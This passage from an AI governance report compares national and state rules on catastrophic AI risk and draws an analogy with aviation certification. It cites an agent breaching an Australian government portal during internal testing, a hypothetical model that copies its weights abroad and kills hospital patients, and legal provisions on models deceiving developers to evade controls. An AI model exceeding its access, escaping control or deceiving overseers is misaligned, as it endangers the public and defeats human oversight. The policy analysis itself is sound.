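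Governments can learn more from small incidents, which are more frequent and do little damage. The Medicare breach showed that a company's internal test could reach a foreign government's server, and that the company warned that government poorly. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Countries can learn by trial and error about the early steps towards a disaster if they hear about each other's failures.

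### How long does one country's rule hold?

If the United States required effective safeguards on every closed American model with a dangerous ability, the rule would keep that ability from attackers only until someone abroad published the weights of an equally capable model.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its researchers combined scores from many benchmarks into a single index of ability. They measured the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model then available and counting back to the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better than it.

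This is a generous way to decide that an open-weight model has caught up. To account for uncertainty in the scores, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it won at least 5 per cent of these comparisons. When they required its estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. By this stricter comparison, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, was about five months behind. It scored about 152, higher than GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153).

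British and American government testers reached similar results. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only cyber abilities.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
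| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as wide as public benchmarks show. That would raise Epoch AI's average to nearly eight months.

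The gap can also change. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. It cautions that its 2026 result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. It also warns against applying the result to other abilities, so the gap for help with biological weapons may not be four months.

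Attackers have little reason to wait for lower prices. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the models would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

A few months' head start helps with cyber defence, because companies with early access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. It helps much less against a biological weapon. In 2020 the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and a defender might not know which disease to prepare for.

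Once the lag ends, the first country can't restore its protection by tightening its own rule, because copies of the model are on private computers, where no developer can monitor or withdraw them. A common minimum could close this gap only if it covered open-weight models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models doesn't cover open-weight models so far.

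### Would a deal between the United States and China be enough?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so rules agreed by those two governments could cover most of the dangerous work. Two governments could also agree faster than a large group. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* contrasts the 1947 trade talks, in which 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, with the round that began in 1986, which had 125 parties and took 91 months.

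For loss of control, this objection to worldwide rules is largely right as long as only companies in the two countries can train the most capable systems. The deal would have to cover models that companies use internally, and the two governments would need a way to check on each other. Since the hardware supply chain is global, they would probably need other countries' help.

A deal between the United States and China would work against biological weapons only until a developer in a third country caught up and published its model's weights. That could take longer than Chinese companies now take to catch up with American ones, but nobody has measured it. The two governments could use that time to bring in other countries, and the protocol they have discussed for keeping advanced models away from terrorists would be a natural place to start.

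A bilateral deal would do less for countries outside it, because neither government would have much reason to insist that OpenAI warn Australia promptly. Countries that host no frontier developer need to be part of an agreement on warnings, even if they add little to an agreement on training.

### What if the common rule is wrong?

A mistake in a common rule can affect every country that follows it. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Countries took nearly three decades to agree on a correction.

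A common safety test for AI could fail in the same way. Suppose three countries each use a different test, and each test has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three tests miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If the countries share one test, the chance is 20 per cent. In practice the errors wouldn't be fully independent, since a model that can recognise one test may well recognise the others, but three different tests would still catch more dangerous abilities than a single shared test.

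This is a good reason not to standardize every detail. Countries could agree that developers must test for certain dangers and that governments must share the results, while each country chooses its own methods. Sharing matters because when a model fails a test in Japan, the result can't help protect people in Brazil unless Brazil's government learns of it.

The agreement also needs a way to change. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* suggests periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless member countries renew it. But if a rule on catastrophic risk expires during a political dispute, the world may have no protection when it most needs it. It would be safer to schedule a review and keep the old rule in force until countries agree on a new one.

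### Could one large market act alone?

If the European Union required safety tests before sale, the Brussels effect could spread the benefit to other countries without a treaty. Such a rule may achieve a lot for commercial closed models.

A condition on sales would have been less useful in June. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so the condition would have covered it only if the company's private tests were also included. Such conditions also give little leverage over a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in that market. Blocking the official download page wouldn't stop an attacker from finding another copy.

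A smaller market that cannot legally require testing has even less influence. In Britain, pre-release testing by AISI is voluntary, and according to Mondaq, Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first major model not submitted for it, by Anthropic's decision.

The United States is the exception because it is a large market and the home of many frontier developers. It could regulate their training, internal use and sales without other countries' consent. Such rules would substantially reduce the risk of loss of control, and they would have covered both of the 2026 incidents. But they would not stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights a few months later.

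### What if countries disagree about the odds?

There has never been an AI catastrophe, so nobody can measure the probability of one from past cases. A government that thinks the danger is remote may see a common rule as a burden with no benefit.

Governments can agree on some precautions without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. Country A puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year, and country B at 1 in 100,000. A's expected loss is $10 billion a year and B's is $100 million. A testing rule that halves the risk is worth $5 billion a year to A and $50 million to B. Both should want the rule if it costs $20 million a year, but only A should want it if it costs $2 billion a year.

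Disagreement about the odds is therefore a reason to start with cheap precautions, such as testing and warnings, and to be more hesitant about halting development. The calculation doesn't help with a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at zero, and it works poorly for human extinction, which can't sensibly be given a price.

Better tests may slowly narrow the disagreement. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model without a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that having the ability doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a non-expert make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests whose results would plainly justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model gives non-experts dangerous help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil,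 whose work the review also covers, want developers to provide evidence of safety instead of leaving governments to prove danger. Until countries settle this dispute, they could accept a common duty to test but couldn't agree on what must happen after a worrying result.

### Weak agreements and protected companies

Agreements among many countries often set weak requirements. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. The main danger of a weak common minimum for AI is that developers and reluctant governments could cite it as proof that the problem is solved.

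*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* suggests getting around this by having a critical mass of important countries agree on demanding rules for a narrow subject. That could work well for loss of control because so few countries matter, but an agreement on misuse would have to include every country whose companies publish the weights of highly capable models.

Common rules may also protect established companies. A single international body gives lobbyists one place to focus on, although having many separate bodies also favors large companies, which can afford to lobby them all when small ones can't. The US competition regulator's worry about "moat digging" applies here. Mondaq reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors can coordinate on safety. Companies could use such an exemption to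 slow one another down without making anyone safer.

A size threshold can exempt most small firms, and a public laboratory can run the tests so that a rival doesn't write them. Neither measure fully answers the objection for open-weight models, because a rule against publishing the most dangerous weights would protect closed developers from cheap competition even if they had no part in writing it. Whether that protection is acceptable depends on how dangerous it would be to publish the weights.

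### Which duties should countries share?

The argument supports a short list of common duties and leaves the rest to each country.

| Duty or decision | Who should set it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the most capable models before release and before risky internal use | Common minimum | People abroad bear part of the risk but can't order the tests |
| Holding back weights that would give real help with weapons of mass death | Common minimum | One release can defeat every other country's safeguards |
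| Protecting such weights from theft | Common minimum | A thief can remove the safeguards |
| Warning affected countries about serious incidents | Common minimum | They may not discover the incident themselves |
| Choice of test methods | Each country, with shared results | Different tests catch different dangers |
| Licences, fines and compensation | Each country | Different systems can produce the same level of care |
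| Protection of hospitals, power grids and other networks | Each country | Most of the benefit stays at home |

The duty to hold back weights needs the narrowest wording. AISI lists benefits of open-weight models, such as private hosting and safety research that requires access to the weights. The weakest-link problem and the limits of national defences justify giving up some of these benefits to reduce the risk of biological weapons, but not to restrict most cyber abilities, because defenders use the same models and countries can do a good deal to protect themselves. For those abilities, a common delay might be enough, with developers giving defenders access for some months before publishing the weights. This would make the present lag more dependable.

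The duty to test AI systems before internal use bears most directly on loss of control. It is also the most intrusive, since it applies to research that a company or government may want to keep secret. Countries could begin with agents with internet access, because those can already reach computers abroad.

Prompt warnings are the easiest duty to justify. They impose little burden, and they help with all three dangers even if the countries involved disagree about everything else. A law that makes OpenAI report to an American authority doesn't by itself inform Australia, so the duty has to include warning the country where the harm occurred. Each country would also need to name an office that reads such warnings at any hour and can pass them to the people who run the affected system. OpenAI sent its email about the Medicare portal to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public,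 and Services Australia found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check.

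## How similar are the existing rules on catastrophic AI risk?

Some laws already require AI developers to plan for catastrophes and report serious incidents. The most detailed are in three American states. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which had bipartisan support and passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork.

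The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. South Korea and China have rules that partly overlap with the EU's. The state entries in the table are based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

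| Law | Who is covered | Definition of catastrophe | Published safety plan | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million annual revenue | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
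| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Yes | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Yes, from 2028 | Same as New York | Yearly, from 2028 | Same as New York | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue cut-off | "Systemic risk", with no casualty figure | Plan goes to the regulator; Code requires a public summary in some cases | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Code requires outside evaluators in most cases | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
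| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations or more, plus other criteria | None with a figure | No; results go to the ministry | None fixed | No | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order | January 2026 |
| China's AI and cybersecurity rules | Generative AI services open to the public; no computing cut-off | None in the AI service rules | No; some services need a security assessment | Usually 1 to 4 hours, for serious cyber incidents | No | Set by other laws | August 2023 for AI services; November 2025 for cyber reports |

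The EU's duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American laws' threshold of 10^26.

### Similar words, different strength

The three state laws are very similar. New York's law originally covered only models that had cost more than $100 million to train, but legislators later replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState. All three laws now define catastrophic risk in almost identical words and list the same ten topics for a safety plan, including cybersecurity, third-party assessment and the risks of internal use. A company that writes a good plan for California can use most of it in the other two states.

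Some differences remain. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that New York exempts academic research at its universities, while California doesn't. New York also has no whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and Illinois both require an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates for the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois goes further than California by requiring them. The main new duty in Illinois is the audit.

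The similarity is less reassuring because each developer chooses the capability thresholds and precautions in its own plan. The state can fine a developer for breaking its plan, but a developer that finds its plan too demanding can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Two companies could therefore obey the same statute while accepting very different levels of risk.

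Enforcement is also difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audit should help, because the auditor can read unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't receive a fee that depends on the result. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the audit report. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own plan, so a developer with a modest plan can still pass.

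The fines differ much more than the definitions. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $600 million in the EU, but California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The state laws also require smaller frontier developers to report critical incidents, but the sections that set penalties for failing to report mention only large developers.

The states' definition of catastrophe also has gaps. It counts damage from a single incident, so a model that carried out a thousand separate attacks, each causing $10 million in damage, might never reach the $1 billion threshold. The EU's broader idea of systemic risk avoids this problem. The Code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first three correspond roughly to the American list.

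There is less to compare outside these jurisdictions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. They found that most had institutions responsible for AI but were weaker at evaluating models and checking compliance. At most seven countries (fewer than 30 per cent) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They also found clear gaps in sharing information about risks across borders.

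### One incident under six sets of rules

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue is testing an unreleased model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The company runs parts of the test in New York and Illinois. On Monday the model copies its weights to a rented server abroad. On Thursday the copy shuts down a hospital network in country C, and two patients die. The company learns of each event on the day it happens.

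| Law | After Monday's copying | After Thursday's deaths | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Within 15 days, but only if the model deceived the company | Within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
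| EU, if its rules cover the model | Within 5 days under the Code | Within 2 days for the hospital disruption and 10 for the deaths | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| South Korea | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline | Nobody, unless the incident affects Korea |
| China | No duty on this company | No duty on this company | Nobody |

Under the state laws, stolen or copied model weights count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. The same condition applies to loss of control. Before anyone is hurt, the company has to report only if the model used deception to get around the company's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

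The 24-hour rule has the same weakness, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If the company discovered that its model was about to attack the hospitals, it might have no duty to warn anyone until the first patient was hurt. A court could read the law more broadly, since "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" also counts as a critical safety incident, but a company shouldn't need a court ruling to know whether it must send a warning.

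The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would partly fix this by counting unauthorised copying of weights and loss of control as critical incidents even if nobody is hurt.

Even after the deaths, none of these laws clearly requires the company to tell country C. The 24-hour warning, which applies if other patients are still in danger, must go to an appropriate authority. That could be the police in C, but calling an American agency would probably be enough. California and Illinois expressly let their officials pass incident reports to state bodies and the federal government. New York's office may pass them to "other governmental entities", which could include a foreign government, but it doesn't have to share them.

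China's deadlines are the shortest, but they apply to operators of networks in China that suffer a serious cyber incident. They might cover a Chinese developer whose own network was compromised, but they would not require an American developer to warn a Chinese hospital.

The Medicare breach was less serious than this invented case. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and nothing suggests property damage near $1 billion. California's law was the only one of the three in force in June 2026, and it probably didn't require a report unless OpenAI's agent deceived the company in the way the statute describes. OpenAI may therefore have waited 83 days to warn Australia without breaking that law.

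### Does EU law miss models that companies use internally?

Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market, so incidents in controlled tests may fall outside the EU's rules. He adds that the Digital Services Act offers limited help, because it covers large platforms and search engines, not the internal models of the companies that run them.

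His claim is largely right for a model that a company never releases. Article 2 of the Act excludes most work done before a model reaches the EU market, though the Act may still apply if the company's staff use the model's output in the Union.

The claim is too broad for a model that the company intends to sell in the EU. Article 55 of the Act requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen during training. Companies that sign the Code promise to assess risks throughout the model's life.

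The Act's preamble makes the position less clear. It says that duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A preamble can guide a court but doesn't create duties by itself. The Commission could cite the statement about systemic risk to argue that a dangerous internal model is covered, and the developer could cite Article 2 in reply.

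An accident before release is the hardest case. The company would have to deal with the cause by the time it sold the model in the EU, but it probably wouldn't have to report the accident when it happened. For the Medicare breach, the duty to report could depend on whether OpenAI's agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe, though this wouldn't have made any difference to Australia.

The American states deal with internal use more directly. Their laws cover developers that have started training a frontier model, even if they never release it. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets them choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state office must agree to the new schedule.

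The state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment and can't order a better one under these provisions. The summaries are confidential, which protects security but prevents people in other states and countries from seeing them. A company must publish a transparency report only once it makes the model available to others, so it could use a dangerous model internally for six months without the public learning anything about it.

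### Can states go further than Congress?

The United States is now debating whether federal law should override these state rules. The debate resembles the international one, except that Congress can impose a common minimum on unwilling states and can also forbid stricter state rules.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, Broadband Breakfast reports. In December, President Trump tried to curb state AI laws through Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband funds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President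 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override state AI laws that conflict with it. EPIC said the commission lacked the authority to do this. In a related dispute, the Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI act, but Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled.

Congress has clearer authority, but its members disagree about how to use it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reports. The draft's rules for the most powerful models closely resembled those of the three states but required audits twice a year, according to IAPP's *A View From DC*. Groups from industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft,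 according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The two introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9(b) would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on three subjects, which Broadband Breakfast lists as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends this restriction as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

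In some ways the July bill is stricter than the state laws. It would require an annual audit, and the largest developers would also need an assessment by a federally licensed verification organisation. But it covers a different set of companies. The states reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The federal bill defines a large developer as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

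Suppose a new laboratory has earned $60 million in three years and spent $2 billion on AI. The federal bill would treat it as large, but the state rules wouldn't. An older company that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $800 million on AI over three years would be large under the state rules but not the federal bill. The federal test seems better at catching a well-funded laboratory that has little to sell. However, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that federal officials could only raise the bill's thresholds. They couldn't lower the computing threshold if smaller models became dangerous.

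On 19 November Trahan published a plan to turn the bar into "floor preemption". The federal law would set a common minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would prevent Utah from adopting the core of his proposal, while the November plan would allow it as long as Utah's rules were more protective than the federal ones. For example, if Congress chose a 72-hour deadline, the November plan would let Utah require reports within 48 hours but not allow developers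 15 days.

The phrase "more protective" may be hard to apply because neither law is more protective in every case. In the example of the two invented companies, Illinois law would protect people better from the older company and federal law from the new laboratory. A court could compare the laws duty by duty and apply the stricter one each time, but developers would then have to follow parts of several laws, which industry wants to avoid.

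### What do the three sides want?

Industry wants one national standard. Keith reports that at a debate on 1 December, CCIA's Matt Schruers said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach", and that preemption was not an objective in itself. He also wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before requiring one, perhaps using the work of international standards bodies. A floor would give companies a shared starting point but wouldn't guarantee the single set of rules Schruers wants.

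Many state legislators want to keep their powers. In June, 203 of them from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to attack state laws. Fiefia repeated the complaint in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he also said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states should handle matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. That is close to the division that follows from this report's test.

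EPIC's director, Alan Butler, would accept a federal law that matches the strongest state protections. He would let courts use ordinary legal principles to resolve direct contradictions between state and federal duties. A company that could obey both laws would have to do so.

There is a strong case for a common minimum here, since a disaster caused by a laboratory in California could kill people in Utah. The case for preventing stricter state rules is weaker, because few companies are large enough to face the main duties, and a developer can use one thorough audit or one fast reporting system in every state.

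Industry does have a good argument against letting states set more drastic rules. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so if Illinois made developers wait a year before releasing a model, it could delay the model for the whole country. Voters in the other 49 states would have had no say. But Section 9(b) concerns transparency, audits and incident reports, where a stricter state burdens everyone else much less. Trahan's floor is therefore better for those duties, even if Congress reserves the power to delay or halt a release for itself.

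California's law overrides local rules adopted since 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. California, New York and Illinois have also prepared for a federal law. California and New York accept compliance with a federal incident rule in place of their own, and Illinois does the same for its whole act, provided that the federal rule includes equivalent audits.

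The November election makes a floor more likely than it was in July. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan may advance her new version without Obernolte, who hasn't yet agreed to the changes. The roundup cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

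### Who tests a model if its developer declines?

Governments can test models without a new law if developers agree. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute had already been testing models before they were released, and voluntary access let it gain experience without waiting for the government to propose an AI law.

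The weakness of this approach became clear when Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release, as Mondaq reports. British law gave the institute no power to require the company to do so. The decision doesn't show that the model was dangerous or that nobody else tested it.

A high participation rate can be falsely reassuring, because the developers that decline may be the ones with dangerous models. Suppose one of ten models is dangerous, and a government test would detect the danger 80 per cent of the time. If developers submit nine models and the missing one is random, the government has a 72 per cent chance of finding the dangerous model. That chance falls to zero if the missing model is the dangerous one. Developers might decline for harmless reasons, such as a tight schedule, but those with worrying results from their own tests have more reason to avoid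 a government test.

Even a developer that agrees to a test may give the testers too little time or access, or reject their advice. A test just before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during earlier months of internal use.

The American state laws only partly replace voluntary testing. In California, a large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it may answer that they weren't involved. The EU's Code requires outside evaluators in most cases, with exceptions if, for example, the developer can't find qualified ones. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

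In Britain, OpenAI has argued that the AI Security Institute should play a central role in new AI-specific rules. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to give the institute a basis in statute. A law could require developers to submit their most capable models and give the institute enough access to test them properly. It would also have to set consequences for failing, because a developer could otherwise release a model that had failed the tests.

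## How did aviation come to share a level of acceptable risk?

An AI developer can decline a voluntary test and release its model anyway, but a manufacturer can't deliver an airliner until an aviation authority has approved the design. American and European authorities also agree that a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen no more than roughly once in a billion flight hours. A 1944 treaty, inspections of the governments that signed it, and a rough calculation that British regulators did for Concorde all contributed to this shared limit.

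### The bargain of 1944

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, begins by recognizing each state's control of the airspace above its territory. No airline may run a scheduled service into a country without that country's permission. Governments that wanted their airlines to fly abroad therefore needed a way to get permission without every country on a route inspecting every aircraft.

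The arrangement works like this for an airliner registered in country A that flies to country B:

1. A issues a certificate of airworthiness, which the aircraft has to carry.
2. B must recognise the certificate if the requirements behind it are equal to or above the minimum standards set under the treaty (Article 33).
3. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a body that the treaty created, adopts those standards. States promise to work towards the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their own rules (Article 37).
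4. If A can't follow a standard or chooses not to, it must notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO must tell every other state (Article 38).
5. If the aircraft itself fell short of a standard when A certified it, A must list the shortcomings on the certificate. The aircraft may then fly to B only with B's permission (Articles 39 and 40).

This combines mutual recognition with a common minimum, which gives B some protection against a poor test in A.

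Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard just by giving notice, but doing so can put it at a disadvantage. Other governments learn exactly where its rules differ, and they don't have to recognise certificates it issued under weaker requirements.

ICAO can also change the standards without a new treaty because they are in annexes. Its Council adopts the annexes by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states object. The official 2000 edition of ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* lists the treaty amendments then in force, and none changes Articles 33, 37 or 38. The procedure has lasted because the technical detail is in the annexes rather than in the treaty itself.

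The treaty has some large gaps. It doesn't apply to military, customs or police aircraft, much as the EU's AI Act leaves out military systems. A new airworthiness standard applies only to aircraft types whose prototypes are submitted to the authorities at least three years after ICAO adopts the standard, so old designs can keep flying for decades. The Soviet Union didn't join until 1970, but its absence did less damage than a missing member might do to an AI agreement, because Soviet airliners still needed permission to enter other countries' airspace.

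### Who checks the governments?

A certificate is only as reliable as the aviation authority that issued it. A country can copy every ICAO standard into its law and still have too few inspectors to enforce them. For decades ICAO mostly relied on what governments reported about themselves.

In 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether other countries' aviation authorities meet ICAO standards. It doesn't rate individual airlines. If an authority fails, that country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under American flight numbers. Mexico failed in May 2021 and passed again in September 2023. Until then, Aeromexico couldn't add American routes, and its partner Delta had to take its flight numbers off Aeromexico's flights.

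ICAO made its own audits mandatory in 1999. Its auditors look at a country's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors, how it licenses airlines and pilots, and whether it fixes the problems they find. ICAO can't ground an aircraft or fine a government, but it publishes the results, and other countries can act on them. In 2015, after an audit found serious weaknesses in how Thailand licensed its airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating later that year and didn't restore it until 2025.

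These penalties are a kind of market-entry condition, except that they apply to the regulator as well as the company. They can be unfair to a careful airline in a badly run country. They also have little effect on a government whose airlines don't want to fly to the United States or Japan.

Countries still enforce even basic aviation rules unevenly. The treaty obliges states to make pilots follow the rules of the air and to prosecute those who don't. In October 2026, 79 years after the treaty took effect, ICAO called countries' enforcement "inconsistent", according to *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026) from CAPA, an aviation news and analysis company. ICAO's Legal Committee proposed the first guidance document on this duty. It also proposed a platform for reporting possible violations between countries, partly so that the responsible officials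 are "clearly identified and reachable". OpenAI had a similar problem when its warning about the Medicare portal didn't reach the right officials promptly.

Political disputes also take up ICAO's time. Its director of legal affairs said in September that its governing bodies increasingly have to deal with closed airspace, overflight and the shooting down of aircraft (CAPA, *ICAO director of legal affairs*, 2026). He called this a distraction from work on common standards.

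### Where does one in a billion come from?

The figure for acceptable risk comes from national certification guidance, not from the treaty. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives its history. In the 1960s, British regulators had to decide how reliable Concorde's systems should be, and they started from the accident record.

1. At the time, a severe accident happened about once in every million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour.
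2. Roughly 10 per cent of those accidents were due to the design of the aircraft's systems, such as its controls or electrics. The limit for all system failures together was therefore 10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 per hour, or one in 10 million.
3. Adding up the probability of every hazard on an aircraft was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 system failures that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share: 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per hour, or one in a billion.

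The third step is the weakest. *AMJ25.1309*, older European guidance with the same derivation, states that the figure of 100 is assumed "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 such failures, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk.

A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have three severe accidents a year at the accident rate of the 1960s. One type of failure at the one-in-a-billion limit would happen in that fleet about once in 333 years. If the aircraft had 100 such types of failure, one of them would cause a catastrophe about every three years.

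The guidance sorts failures by their worst likely effect. Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often, and engineers apply more rigour to software whose failure would have worse effects.

| Category | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
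| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and aligned its requirements with those of the European authorities later that decade. The one substantive difference left was a separate "hazardous" category, which the Europeans had and the FAA didn't add until August 2024. By then, the two sides had used the same limit for catastrophic failures for about 40 years, even though their categories differed.

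The American regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The one-in-a-billion figure appears only in guidance, and manufacturers may use another method if the FAA accepts it. The FAA adds that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate, and that a manufacturer can't rely on it if experience suggests the failure can happen. No single failure is allowed to lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so a manufacturer can't argue that a part is so reliable that it needs no backup.

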